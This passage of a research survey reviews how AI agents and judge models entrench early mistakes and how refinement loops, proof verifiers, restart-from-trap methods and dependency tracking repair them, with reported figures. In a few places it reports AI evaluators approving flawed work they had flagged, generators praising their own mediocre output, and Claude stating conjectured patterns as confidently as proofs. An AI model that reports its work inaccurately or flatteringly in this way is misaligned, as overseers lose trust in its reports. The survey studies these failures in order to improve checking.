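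The model in the grid game changed its preference six times per decision, while the training agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of transitions, but they were in very different situations. The grid-game model saw the current position and none of its earlier moves, so it had no previous plan to follow and lost no work by switching. The training agents had hours of work behind them. The same model could easily waver for a minute before picking a strategy and then keep it for ten hours. Okcu and colleagues tested one model in one small grid, so their figures may not carry over to longer decisions.

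### When settling early saves effort

Settling early is efficient when the first choice is good. Llama answered 64 of the 100 search questions correctly in all ten runs, and reconsidering its answers to those questions would have helped little. In the grid game, about half of the reasoning came after the preference had settled, so some of it was probably unnecessary.

For the training agents, we can estimate roughly when a switch would be worth trying. Suppose the agent always keeps its best model so far. A failed switch then costs only the improvement $c$ that the agent would have made by continuing. If a successful switch gains $g$ more than continuing would, switching is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above

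$$\frac{c}{c + g}.$$

On GSM8K, the second half of the agent's computation added only 2.1 points and the successful switch gained 17.4, so a switch would be worth trying if it had at least an 11% chance of working. On HumanEval, the second half added 9.8 points and the switch gained 10.8, so the required chance would be about 48%, which makes sticking with the first strategy much easier to defend. The estimates of $g$ may well be too high, because they come from single forks and from runs that were worse than usual. If a successful switch on GSM8K gained only 3 points, the required chance would rise to 41%.

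Keeping the same strategy was hardest to justify on AIME 2025, where scores stayed close to zero and the agents had almost nothing to lose by trying another. They still kept the same strategy in 96% of transitions. This may not have hurt their scores much, since the run that switched strategies when instructed to solved only 2 of the 30 problems.

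## Reports from working mathematics and software systems

People who build AI systems also publish accounts of what went wrong and what they changed. These accounts can show that a failure happened in real use, or that a system worked after a change, but not how common the failure is, because the builders choose which runs to describe. The builders also tend to change several things at once, and they often judge the results themselves.

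### An application builder with a lenient judge

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a scaffold that turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application. The scaffold uses three agents, all running the company's Claude models. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator judges the result.

The engineer separated judging from building because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. Even with this separation, the evaluator in early runs would find real problems, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

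Unlike the language models that judged building designs without the simulator's output, this evaluator had already found the evidence and discounted it, so more evidence would not have helped. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds its grades seemed reasonable, although it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The account gives no error rates from before or after the changes, and the grades were checked only against one person's opinion.

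The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, then grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, that stage of the work fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

The planner describes what the product should do and leaves out most technical detail, because the engineer was concerned that a mistake in a detailed specification would carry over into all the code that followed. The account doesn't compare this precaution with using a more detailed plan.

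A loose specification doesn't define when a feature is finished, so before each stage the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They negotiate, and the generator writes code only once they agree. For a program that lets users make simple video games, the agreement for one stage had 27 criteria.

Such an agreement is itself a commitment that a judge has approved. If both agents overlook something important, the code can pass every test and still be wrong. One level in the finished game maker had a wall that the player couldn't jump past, which may have been the result of such an oversight.

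A single agent given the same request produced an editor that looked fine, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a game that worked, but cost over 20 times as much. The account describes only one run of each, so the improvement could come from the judge, the planner or the extra computation.

In a related experiment on web page design, the engineer told the generator to refine its current design after each verdict if the scores were going well, and otherwise to switch to a completely different one. For a museum's website, the generator had a polished but conventional page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls.

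The agents that Lim and colleagues studied kept their strategy when someone asked them to reconsider it. The design agent had a standing instruction and a new score every round, and starting again meant redoing one web page instead of hours of training. One example isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. The engineer also regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a good reason to save earlier versions.

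### What a stronger model made unnecessary

An earlier version of the scaffold ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop working too early as its context filled. Summarising the earlier conversation did not solve this, so the engineers switched to context resets, which clear the context and start a new agent with a written handoff of the current state and next steps.

A reset could also clear some entrenched mistakes from an agent's context, but not a mistake that the handoff passes on. Anthropic used resets to stop agents from finishing early and doesn't report whether the resets helped with false premises.

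Claude Opus 4.5 rarely stopped work too early, so the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer no longer needed to divide the work into stages either, and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. An attempt to simplify everything at once had given worse results and left it unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer removed one part at a time and checked the effect.

The late check still found faults in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build. The first review found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button didn't record anything. The engineer concluded that a separate evaluator is worth its cost only for work beyond what the generator does reliably alone. Checking at the end also leaves no intermediate approvals for later code to rely on, but by then hours of work may have been built on a fault.

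### A false belief in an agent's notes

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent whose notes preserved a mistake. A developer set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The scaffold summarised the play every 100 turns, compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play, partly to catch false statements.

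At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent confused the two versions and spent many hours trying to find the Tea or hand it over.

The report calls it "context poisoning" when false statements enter many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries. These errors can take a very long time to undo, and the agent may keep pursuing an impossible goal. Repetition probably makes this worse, because correcting the summary helps little if the list of goals still contains the same mistake.

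The critic was an unreliable safeguard, and the report attributes some of the fixations to it. The critic had the same training as the player and read the same notes, so it could easily share the false premise and the confusion about the remake.

For a second run, the developer told the agent to play like a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The agent avoided several of the false beliefs, but it may also have lost useful knowledge at a few critical points.

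Some of the agent's other difficulties also look more like entrenchment than inability. The agent struggled with one maze where the exit looked close but could be reached only by a long detour. A separate instance of the same model, which had to plan the whole route at once, solved the maze on its first attempt. That instance had specialised instructions as well as a separate context, so this is only a rough version of the counterfactual test. The report doesn't include how often fixations happened, and the model is now old.

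### Proofs without an answer key

A broken application usually fails when someone clicks on it, but a mathematical proof in ordinary language can't be tested this way, so the judge has to read it.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a refinement loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge sorts the faults in a proof into critical errors and gaps in justification. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the unproven claim is true and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof. An optional second review removes mistaken findings, and the generator then revises the proof. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the judge five times.

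The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and selected the one it rated highest. Outside evaluators gave the loop 94.5% on a university competition, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

These results are good evidence that the loop works as a whole, but not that its judge is reliable, because Huang and Yang did not measure the judge's error rate. Their impression from long use was that the judge seldom missed a critical error. They also thought a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss, which is true only if its misses are random.

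An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that a system solved five of 18 research problems without human help, at a cost of roughly $50 to $1,000 each. Experts supplied the problems, none of which had a known solution.

The researchers designed the judge's checks around failures they had seen. Models had cited theorems that didn't exist, skipped the hardest step with words like "clearly", or proved an easier statement than the one they were given. The judge starts by comparing the proof's claim with the original problem word by word. It also looks up every cited theorem and checks that the parts of the argument together prove the full claim. It checks each step in detail only if the proof passes all these tests.

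In the runs where GPT-5.5 was both generator and judge, the judge accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is an impressive record, but 17 is a small number. Even if 16% of the judge's approvals were wrong in the long run, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row:

$$(1 - 0.16)^{17} \approx 0.05.$$

The true share of wrong approvals could therefore plausibly be as high as 16%. The 17 proofs also cover only a few projects, so some are probably repeated proofs of the same problem, which weakens the evidence further. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were right.

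In an early version, separate calls to the same model wrote and judged the proofs, and the judge approved flawed proofs more often than in the later system. The later system also used one model for both jobs, so the improvement may have come from its more specific checks, although newer models could also explain it.

When the judge rejects a proof, another agent decides how much to redo. If the plan seems sound, the generator writes a new proof from the same plan. If the plan has gaps, the system revises it, and if the whole approach seems wrong, it starts a new one. Each option has a limit, such as three proofs for each version of a plan, so the system can't keep refining an approach that won't work.

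The QED researchers separated planning from proving because models gave up on a plan at the first hard step and switched to another. Lim and colleagues saw the opposite problem in their agents. On two probability problems, a simpler version of QED kept changing its approach and never finished a proof, while the version with a fixed plan solved both. Telling the simpler version to reconsider more often would probably have made it worse.

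### Most approvals were wrong on the Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, got a much lower success rate. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with its own judge, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The judge passed 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

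| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 answers turned out to be in the existing literature. The other four seemed to be new.

A judge can be fairly good and still produce numbers like these. Suppose that Aletheia answered all 700 problems and that its judge never rejected a right answer. The judge would then have rejected 488 flawed answers and approved 137, a false acceptance rate of 22%. Because the agent could solve very few of the problems, even this rate let through twice as many flawed answers as correct ones. The judge still served its purpose of shortening the list that human experts had to read.

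Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole difference from QED. At a 22% rate per project, QED would have wrongly approved about three of the 13 projects it failed to solve, with only a 4% chance of approving none. But QED also used a later model, and its experts wrote their own problem statements.

The 50 answers in the middle row show why clear statements matter. Aletheia had not received the database's definitions, and it often confused different meanings of a technical term, such as two operations that are both called convolution. Its proofs could then be valid but answer the wrong question. A judge that only checks whether each step follows from the last can't catch this error.

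QED's word-by-word comparison would catch a change to the problem, but not an ambiguity or a mistake in the original. Erdős had misstated one of the problems in a paper. Aletheia solved it as written, and the team learned only after asking outside experts that he had meant something else.

The experts' verdicts are also an inexact standard. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to one of the four problems that had new results. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without further detail. They still disagreed after discussing it.

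### Flawed proofs that look rigorous

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested judges on 21 AI-written research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The simpler judges read each proof all at once or sentence by sentence.

Sun's own method requires the judge to write out each step in more detail, listing separately what the step takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from other literature, and what is trivial. Any outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source. Until the judge finds one, the step stays open, and later steps that use it count as only conditionally established. This is meant to stop an unchecked claim from becoming a settled premise.

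| Judge | Flawed proofs it got wrong (of 10) | Valid proofs it rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's step-level method | 0 | 3 |

(The figures are averages over three trials. A judge had to find the actual fault in a flawed proof to get it right.)

The step-level method missed none of the ten flawed proofs, but it and sentence-by-sentence reading each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. With so few flawed proofs, the step-level method's true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, but Sun suspects that it had trained on the proofs and expert comments, which were public.

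All three simpler judges repeatedly approved the same flawed proof. According to Sun, the proof looked rigorous but made false claims about an area the model didn't know well. Five passes would be little protection against a proof like this.

The stricter method also rejected valid proofs. For example, specialists in one field assume that a certain kind of group is linear, which the general definition doesn't guarantee. The judge didn't apply this convention, so it rejected a proof that left the assumption unstated. A researcher who discards rejected proofs could lose a real discovery.

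In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated judging helps when a judge may reject at most 5% of valid proofs. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each proof up to 64 times and rejected proofs that got enough negative votes. More votes helped at first, but the benefit levelled off. With 16 votes, the judge caught 35.9% of the flawed research-level proofs.

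In their alternative, the model first searches the whole proof for possible errors, then searches smaller and smaller pieces of it. It then examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This method caught 58.0% of the flawed proofs and outperformed voting when both used the same amount of text. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test proofs themselves, so both percentages are probably somewhat too high.

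Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models for that test, but strong models can have the same problem. Using stronger models, their system found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, although the preprints' main results held up after correction. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the system raised in these reviews.

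### Contradictions far from their cause

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes what happens when someone builds on a wrong result for days. Over about two months, Claude proposed the ideas, proofs and code for a series of counting problems, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs and decided how to check them.

Padhi found that a wrong intermediate result spread unnoticed into later work, and that the contradiction eventually appeared far from its cause. In one case, a wrong sign in a formula spoiled two days of output. The results disagreed with known values, but Padhi traced the error to the formula only after noticing that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term.

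The main remedy was to compare each result with an independently known number before building on it. One argument had five steps, and Padhi had checked each step only against the one before, so every check could have passed even if the first step was wrong. A script of about 20 lines then tested the whole chain against seven known values, and all seven matched.

Agreement with a few known values can also mislead. In an analysis of the board game Chomp, one quantity took the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the next was 12 instead of 11. Claude reported patterns like this with the same confidence as results it had proved. In another case, a bug corrupted a sequence only after about the 104th term, so checks on small cases missed it.

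Some of the failures were false rejections. A division bug in one program made it report that no solution existed, however widely it searched, which looked exactly like a real negative result. Padhi began recording how many candidates each search found before comparing them with the data, which helped distinguish searches that were too narrow from those set up incorrectly.

Claude also kept proposing new approaches that brought back earlier obstacles in different notation. Wang, Wen and colleagues found similar loops in failed agent runs. Padhi stopped Claude's loops by asking what result would prove each proposal wrong, and by having Claude check new ideas against a list of those already ruled out.

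According to Padhi, comparison with a known quantity caught every error in the report's list, and inspection caught none. But Padhi's only mathematical training was one university calculus course, so an expert might have spotted some of the errors by reading. The list also can't include errors that nobody has found.

### Why some judges did better

The more successful judges usually compared the work with something the generator hadn't written, such as the original problem, the source of a cited theorem or a known value. The critic in the Pokémon game relied largely on notes that the player had already filled with false statements.

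Access to outside evidence doesn't fully explain how well an evaluator catches mistakes. Anthropic's evaluator had access to the running application but still approved faulty work until the engineer changed its instructions. The olympiad judge saw little more than the problem and the proof, yet its loop did well. Olympiad problems are precisely worded and need only well-known mathematics, so a judge is less likely to misread the problem or lack the knowledge to check the proof.

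A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest test of a proof available in mathematics, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. This removes the risk of a false step that looks rigorous, but the proof may still be of the wrong statement. Feng and colleagues point out that an expert still has to confirm that the formal version means what the mathematician intended. Solutions to many of the 50 misread Erdős problems could have passed a formal check.

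## Trials of cutting back and restarting

If a mistake persists because it stays in the text, one remedy is to delete it. The system finds where the work went wrong, removes everything from that point on, and has the model continue from what is left. A refinement loop, by contrast, usually leaves the faulty draft in view and adds a critique below it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong drafts bias later reasoning towards similar errors, even when the prompt labels them as wrong. Starting over also removes the mistake, but it discards any sound work that came before it.

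Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch, 60% of the time from a sound opening, and 5% of the time from an opening with a mistake in it. A well-placed cut is better than starting over, but a cut that comes too late leaves the mistake in. If $p$ is the chance that the cut removes the mistake, cutting beats starting over only when

$$0.60\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) > 0.40,$$

which means $p$ has to be above about 64%. The remedy therefore depends on the locator, the part of the system that decides where to cut. In the late cuts that Iwase and colleagues made, flawed attempts typically continued along similar lines, sometimes to a different wrong answer.

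### Cutting before a wrong assumption

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested cutting back and restarting on four reasoning models in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They define a trap as the first passage where a wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification greatly narrows the later reasoning. They don't count arithmetic slips.

Chen and colleagues found traps in 89% of 484 failed attempts at mathematics problems. The high percentage is not very surprising, because any attempt that ends in a wrong answer must contain a mistake that the model didn't fix. Another language model, GLM-4.7, labelled the traps and was given the right answers. Two people checked 100 of its labels, with 93% agreement. But in about 9% of the attempts collected for training, GLM-4.7 reported a trap that the model never escaped, although the final answer was right. They left those attempts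 out.

Better evidence comes from cutting attempts off at different points and having the same model continue from there. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later attempt to check or rethink | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
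| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Cutting before the trap worked best for every model, but more than four in five of those continuations still failed. Removing the wrong assumption was often not enough, either because the model made it again or because it couldn't solve the problem anyway. The comparison leaves out fresh starts, so it doesn't show that keeping the opening works better than restarting. About 44% of traps came in the first fifth of the text, where cutting back is close to restarting.

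To apply this to new problems, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the labels. It reads an attempt and predicts where the trap is and how likely the generator is to recover if it carries on. (For training, they measured the second quantity with 36 continuations from points after each trap.) The system then follows three rules:

- If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, it leaves the attempt alone.
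- If the chance is between 10% and 60%, it cuts before the trap and continues normally.
- If the chance is 10% or less, it cuts at the same place but makes the continuation more random, or adds a few sentences telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

In one geometry problem, the generator assumed in the twelfth passage that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, which was false. According to Chen and colleagues, later reasoning in cases like this tends to justify the assumption instead of revising it. The system cut just before the assumption. The generator then worked out the figure again, found that it was irregular, and reached the right answer. This example shows what the method can do, but the researchers chose it, so the averages over five sets of problems are more informative:

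| Model size (parameters) | Average of four attempts | Best of four, chosen by a process verifier | With trap-aware restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| 20 billion | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| 120 billion | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

Each method had four attempts per problem, but restarting used 20% to 39% more tokens because the model had to rewrite the deleted parts. The largest model did slightly worse with restarts. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of its openings were nearly right and that cutting them discarded useful work. The locator was also much smaller than this model, so it may have misjudged reasoning that was too difficult for it to assess.

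Deciding when not to cut mattered more than finding the exact place to cut. On four of the problem sets, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 71.5% without restarts. Cutting at every detected trap lowered the average to 69.1%, while following the rules above raised it to 73.9%. Cutting at a fixed point, such as halfway through, gave about 73%, so predicting the trap's position added only about one percentage point.

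### Learning where to cut from the results

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, used no labels for mistakes. They first cut failed attempts by a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, at ten equally spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each point. In the attempts they show, the success rate was high from the early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The drop looks like the effect of a wrong turn, and it resembles the falls in prefix value that Shen and colleagues measured in coding agents. Later cuts also left less room to finish, because the opening and the continuation shared a fixed length limit, and this may explain part of the drop.

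Their locator is a small network that scores the paragraph breaks in an attempt. During training it picks eight breaks in a failed attempt, and the generator writes eight continuations from each. If $r_i$ is the share of continuations from break $i$ that reach the right answer, the training signal for that break is

$$r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

Suppose one break leads to six right answers out of eight, and the average break leads to three. The first break's signal is $0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375$, so the network learns to prefer breaks like it. Training requires known answers, but nobody has to identify the mistake. However, if the generator repeats a misconception after every break and always fails, all the signals are zero and the network learns nothing from that misconception.

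A second small network, also trained with known answers, selects which attempts to redo. This method averaged 55.3% accuracy across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.1% for ordinary attempts, with up to 32 generations per problem for both.

Most of this gain probably came from finishing within the limit of 8,192 tokens. On one set of problems, Qwen3-4B's ordinary attempts averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many must have been cut off. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage disappeared for two of the three models they tested and shrank from 30 points to 7 for the third. Helping a model finish is useful, but the gain is weak evidence about the effect of removing false premises.

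Cutting correct work did little harm in the main test. Accuracy was 55.2% when the system redid every attempt, including those that looked right, and 55.6% when it redid only the most doubtful 64%. The risk was greater when the answers were already more accurate. One model had reached 87.0% on a set of problems after revising its answers, and a further round of cuts lowered this to 82.0%.

### What replaces the deleted text

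After a cut, the generator may write the same thing again, so Jeon and colleagues added the instruction "Resolve this concisely." This had almost no effect when inserted into the model's own text, but helped much more as a new user message. Even an empty user message helped. Adding "Wait" worked well in Tsui's tests, but mostly in models that rarely wrote such words on their own, unlike the reasoning models here.

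The replacement can also record what went wrong. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small models to backtrack in puzzles with exact checkers. In one type of puzzle, the model has to find a path through a network but sees only the next possible moves, so it may reach a dead end several moves after a wrong choice. Models trained only on correct paths solved 3.8% of these puzzles, compared with 76.5% for models also trained on failed branches and where to return after them.

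Deleting a failed branch removes the record that it failed, so the model can take it again. In 4×4 sudoku, Beresnev and colleagues got better results by leaving a short note summarizing the abandoned branch and the checker's reason for rejecting it. The note records why the branch failed but leaves out the faulty reasoning that could lead the model into it again. This depends on the checker's reason being correct, which isn't guaranteed when the checker is a language model rather than an exact one.

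A model that chooses a better point to return to won't necessarily continue better from there. In sudoku, extra training on failed branches improved the models' choice of return point but usually lowered the share of puzzles they solved.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) creates training data by cutting a failed attempt back to its last constructive paragraph and inserting a hint there. The finished example does not contain the known mistake.

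### Finding a misunderstood message

Morosini and colleagues, whose flight example appeared earlier, developed a way to find the misread message after the user rejects a proposal. It considers each option the user might want. If that option is right, every stored constraint that excludes it must be wrong.

Suppose the assistant has stored "before 6 p.m.", "nonstop" and "under $300", and the user rejects the only flight that meets all three. Two other flights fail only on the departure time, and one fails only because it has a stop. If each of these is equally likely to be the flight the user wants, the time constraint is wrong with probability 2/3 and the nonstop constraint with probability 1/3. In general, if $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants option $x$, the probability that constraint $i$ is wrong is

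$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\big[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\big].$$

The system removes a constraint if this probability is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise continues. Removing one constraint leaves the later ones in place, whereas cutting a text deletes everything after the cut.

The main tests used a guessing game in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average number of extra questions, confirmations and wrong guesses before the assistant found the answer.

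| Repair | Planted errors, everyday things | Planted errors, 200 bird species | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 |
| Always remove the most suspect constraint | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Always ask the user to confirm it | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Remove, ask or carry on, depending on the probability | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

Starting over took a lot of effort because the assistant could misread the answers again. Removing constraints without asking also took a lot of effort with planted errors, probably because it often removed correct constraints that the assistant then had to recover. On restaurant and hotel requests, where one question could recover a lost detail, removing constraints without asking was the repair that took the least effort.

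Morosini and colleagues also had the assistant's own model, Llama 3.1 8B, pick out its most suspect interpretations. When their method picked them instead, and the repair procedure stayed the same, recovery took 41% fewer interactions. The model's original misreadings may also have affected its diagnosis.

The method isn't given the answer, but it gets a lot of help. The user's rejection shows that something is wrong, the list of options always includes the right one, and the simulated user confirms constraints without error. Real users sometimes change their minds, and the method would treat such a change as a misreading.

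### Training on the openings of failed attempts

Another approach trains the generator to recover from bad openings, so no locator is needed. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They had the model attempt thousands of mathematics problems 128 times each and picked 2,147 that it solved nearly every time, but not every time.

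For each problem, the researchers took one wrong attempt and kept enough of its opening that the model, continuing from there, succeeded only about 50% of the time. They then trained the model to continue from these openings, rewarding right answers. This made rare failures common enough to learn from. In 16 tries, a model fails less than once on average at a problem it solves 95% of the time, but eight times at one it solves 50% of the time.

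The trained model averaged 44.5% on five sets of test problems, up from 40.6%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%. Cutting every failed attempt at the halfway point, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3%, so the exact cutting point made little difference.

To measure recovery, Kim and colleagues gave models the openings of right and wrong attempts at 131 problems. These are the results when the opening was 30% of the full attempt:

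| Model | No opening | Opening of a wrong attempt | Opening of a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training on failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The trained model lost 6.5 points from a bad opening, compared with 12.0 for the original. The same pattern held for longer openings, although both models did worse as the openings got longer. A model trained on new problems of medium difficulty had similar overall accuracy but lost 16.9 points from a bad opening, so the better recovery wasn't just a side effect of higher accuracy.

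The trained model also made less use of good openings. Compared with the original, it was 8.6 points better after a bad opening and 4.8 points worse after a good one. At these rates, the training improves results overall only if more than about 36% of openings are bad ($4.8/(8.6+4.8)$). In the ten-step chain described earlier, the judge let a mistake into 28% of the finished chains, and fewer of the unfinished ones. A model that builds on work approved by a judge like that might do better without this training. The 36% figure is rough because it comes from one small model and a selected set of problems.

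### When the generator looks for its own mistakes

Known answers or a user's rejection helped guide all the main methods above, at least during training. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in their own reasoning. Eight models wrote their solutions one complete step at a time, which made mistakes easier to locate than in continuous text.

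For comparison, three Claude models marked the first mistake in each wrong solution, and all three agreed in 68% of cases. By their verdicts, the tested models cut early enough to remove the first mistake between 36% and 90% of the time, and larger models generally did better. The weakest model's 36% is well below the 64% needed in the opening example.

Continuations were 2.7 times as likely to succeed after cuts that removed the mistake as after cuts that left it in. This may be partly because a model is more likely to find its mistake in a problem it understands. The Claude models could also have missed some of the same mistakes as the models they were checking.

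Those tests used an answer key to select the wrong solutions. When the models had to judge their own answers as well, they passed about a quarter of the wrong ones and flagged about a quarter of the right ones. Overall, the loop fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, the loop helps only when

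$$0.108\,(1-a) > 0.039\,a,$$

or when $a$ is below about 73%. The true threshold will differ between models, but the more accurate a generator already is, the more good work a loop like this puts at risk. The models also got worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on.

A system can cut in the wrong place even when its checker correctly reports a problem. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. In the shirt example, a checker could reject the last step because a 20% discount on the wrong answer, $48, doesn't give $40. If the system cuts only that step, the generator will add $8 to $40 again.

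A locator that shares the generator's misconception is especially likely to make this error, because it accepts adding back 20% as correct. Each retry then begins with the wrong method already in place. Starting over would be better here, since three of the eight openings in that example used the right method.

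## Trials of tracking and withdrawing dependent conclusions

Cutting text deletes everything after the cut, including results that never depended on the mistake. A system that records the reasons for each conclusion can be more selective. In 1979, Jon Doyle described such a program, called a truth maintenance system. When a belief loses all its support, the program withdraws it and then re-examines the beliefs that relied on it.

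Suppose a research agent is studying a company and has recorded five statements:

| Statement | Recorded support | After A falls |
|---|---|---|
| A. The factory closed in March | A news story | Withdrawn |
| B. The company made 400 factory workers redundant | The company's accounts | Stands |
| C. The factory produced nothing in April | A | Withdrawn |
| D. The company's total output fell in April | C | Withdrawn |
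| E. Workers at the factory lost their jobs | A alone, or B alone | Stands |

The agent then learns that the news story was about a different factory. It withdraws C, which rested only on A, and D, which depended on C. It keeps E, which B still supports. Without D, the agent no longer has a reason to think output fell, but it hasn't learned that output held steady.

The record has to show that either A or B is enough for E. If E had needed both, withdrawing A would have meant withdrawing E too. A system that stores only the links can't distinguish these cases. If it withdraws everything connected to A, it loses E, and if it keeps every conclusion with one surviving link, it also keeps those that needed both.

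### Blocking and undoing commitments

Abaskohi and colleagues' DeepRewind, which uses the recovery cost described earlier, adds a record like this to Open Deep Research. It stores the investigation as a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plans and draft passages. The links record, for example, that a piece of evidence contradicts a claim or that a draft passage depends on a commitment. Before the agent accepts a commitment, GPT-4o reads the graph and predicts how the commitment would change it. The prediction can include new claims and plans but not new sources or evidence.

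The system then estimates how hard the commitment would be to undo, using three numbers between 0 and 1:

- $\kappa$, how much the commitment narrows the range of hypotheses still in play
- $\lambda$, the share of the evidence on the claim that contradicts it, weighted by reliability
- $\gamma$, the recovery cost

It also estimates $TC$, the chance that later research would expose a contradiction. The risk is

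$$q = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}\,(1 - TC),$$

and the system blocks the commitment if $q$ is above 0.35. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and no clear winner. The agent can then look for more evidence or reword the claim.

In one example, an agent compares ways to supply the world's electricity by 2050. It gives a 62% probability to the case for renewables with storage and 38% to that for a mix that includes nuclear power. The agent is about to make renewables its main conclusion, but the system recommends first searching for evidence about reliability in extreme weather.

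This rule does little to stop the commitments that agents make earliest. If the agent has found no evidence against a claim, $\lambda$ is zero, so the average of the three numbers can't exceed 2/3. With $TC$ at its default of 0.5, the risk is then at most 0.33, and the rule allows the commitment. The rule could therefore have allowed the choice of the 2021 snooker final, unless GPT-4o had rated later research as unlikely to expose a mistake. Abaskohi and colleagues saw failures of this type, where reliable but incomplete evidence made a commitment look safe.

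After the agent accepts a commitment, the system checks it against each new piece of evidence. It rolls the commitment back if a reliable source strongly contradicts the claim and the estimated belief in the claim falls below 0.5. It then withdraws any reasoning that served only that commitment and marks the plans and draft passages that depend on it as stale. Findings with independent support stay, as E did in the example.

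Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind with four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. On average, recall (the share of the reference insights that appeared in the reports) rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of the reports' insights that matched the reference rose by 3.1 points. The table shows what each part of DeepRewind contributed when GPT-4o was the agent. Its recall figures are for one of the two sets.

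| Version | Recall | Commitments later invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research alone | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| With graph and predictions, but no intervention | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| With rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
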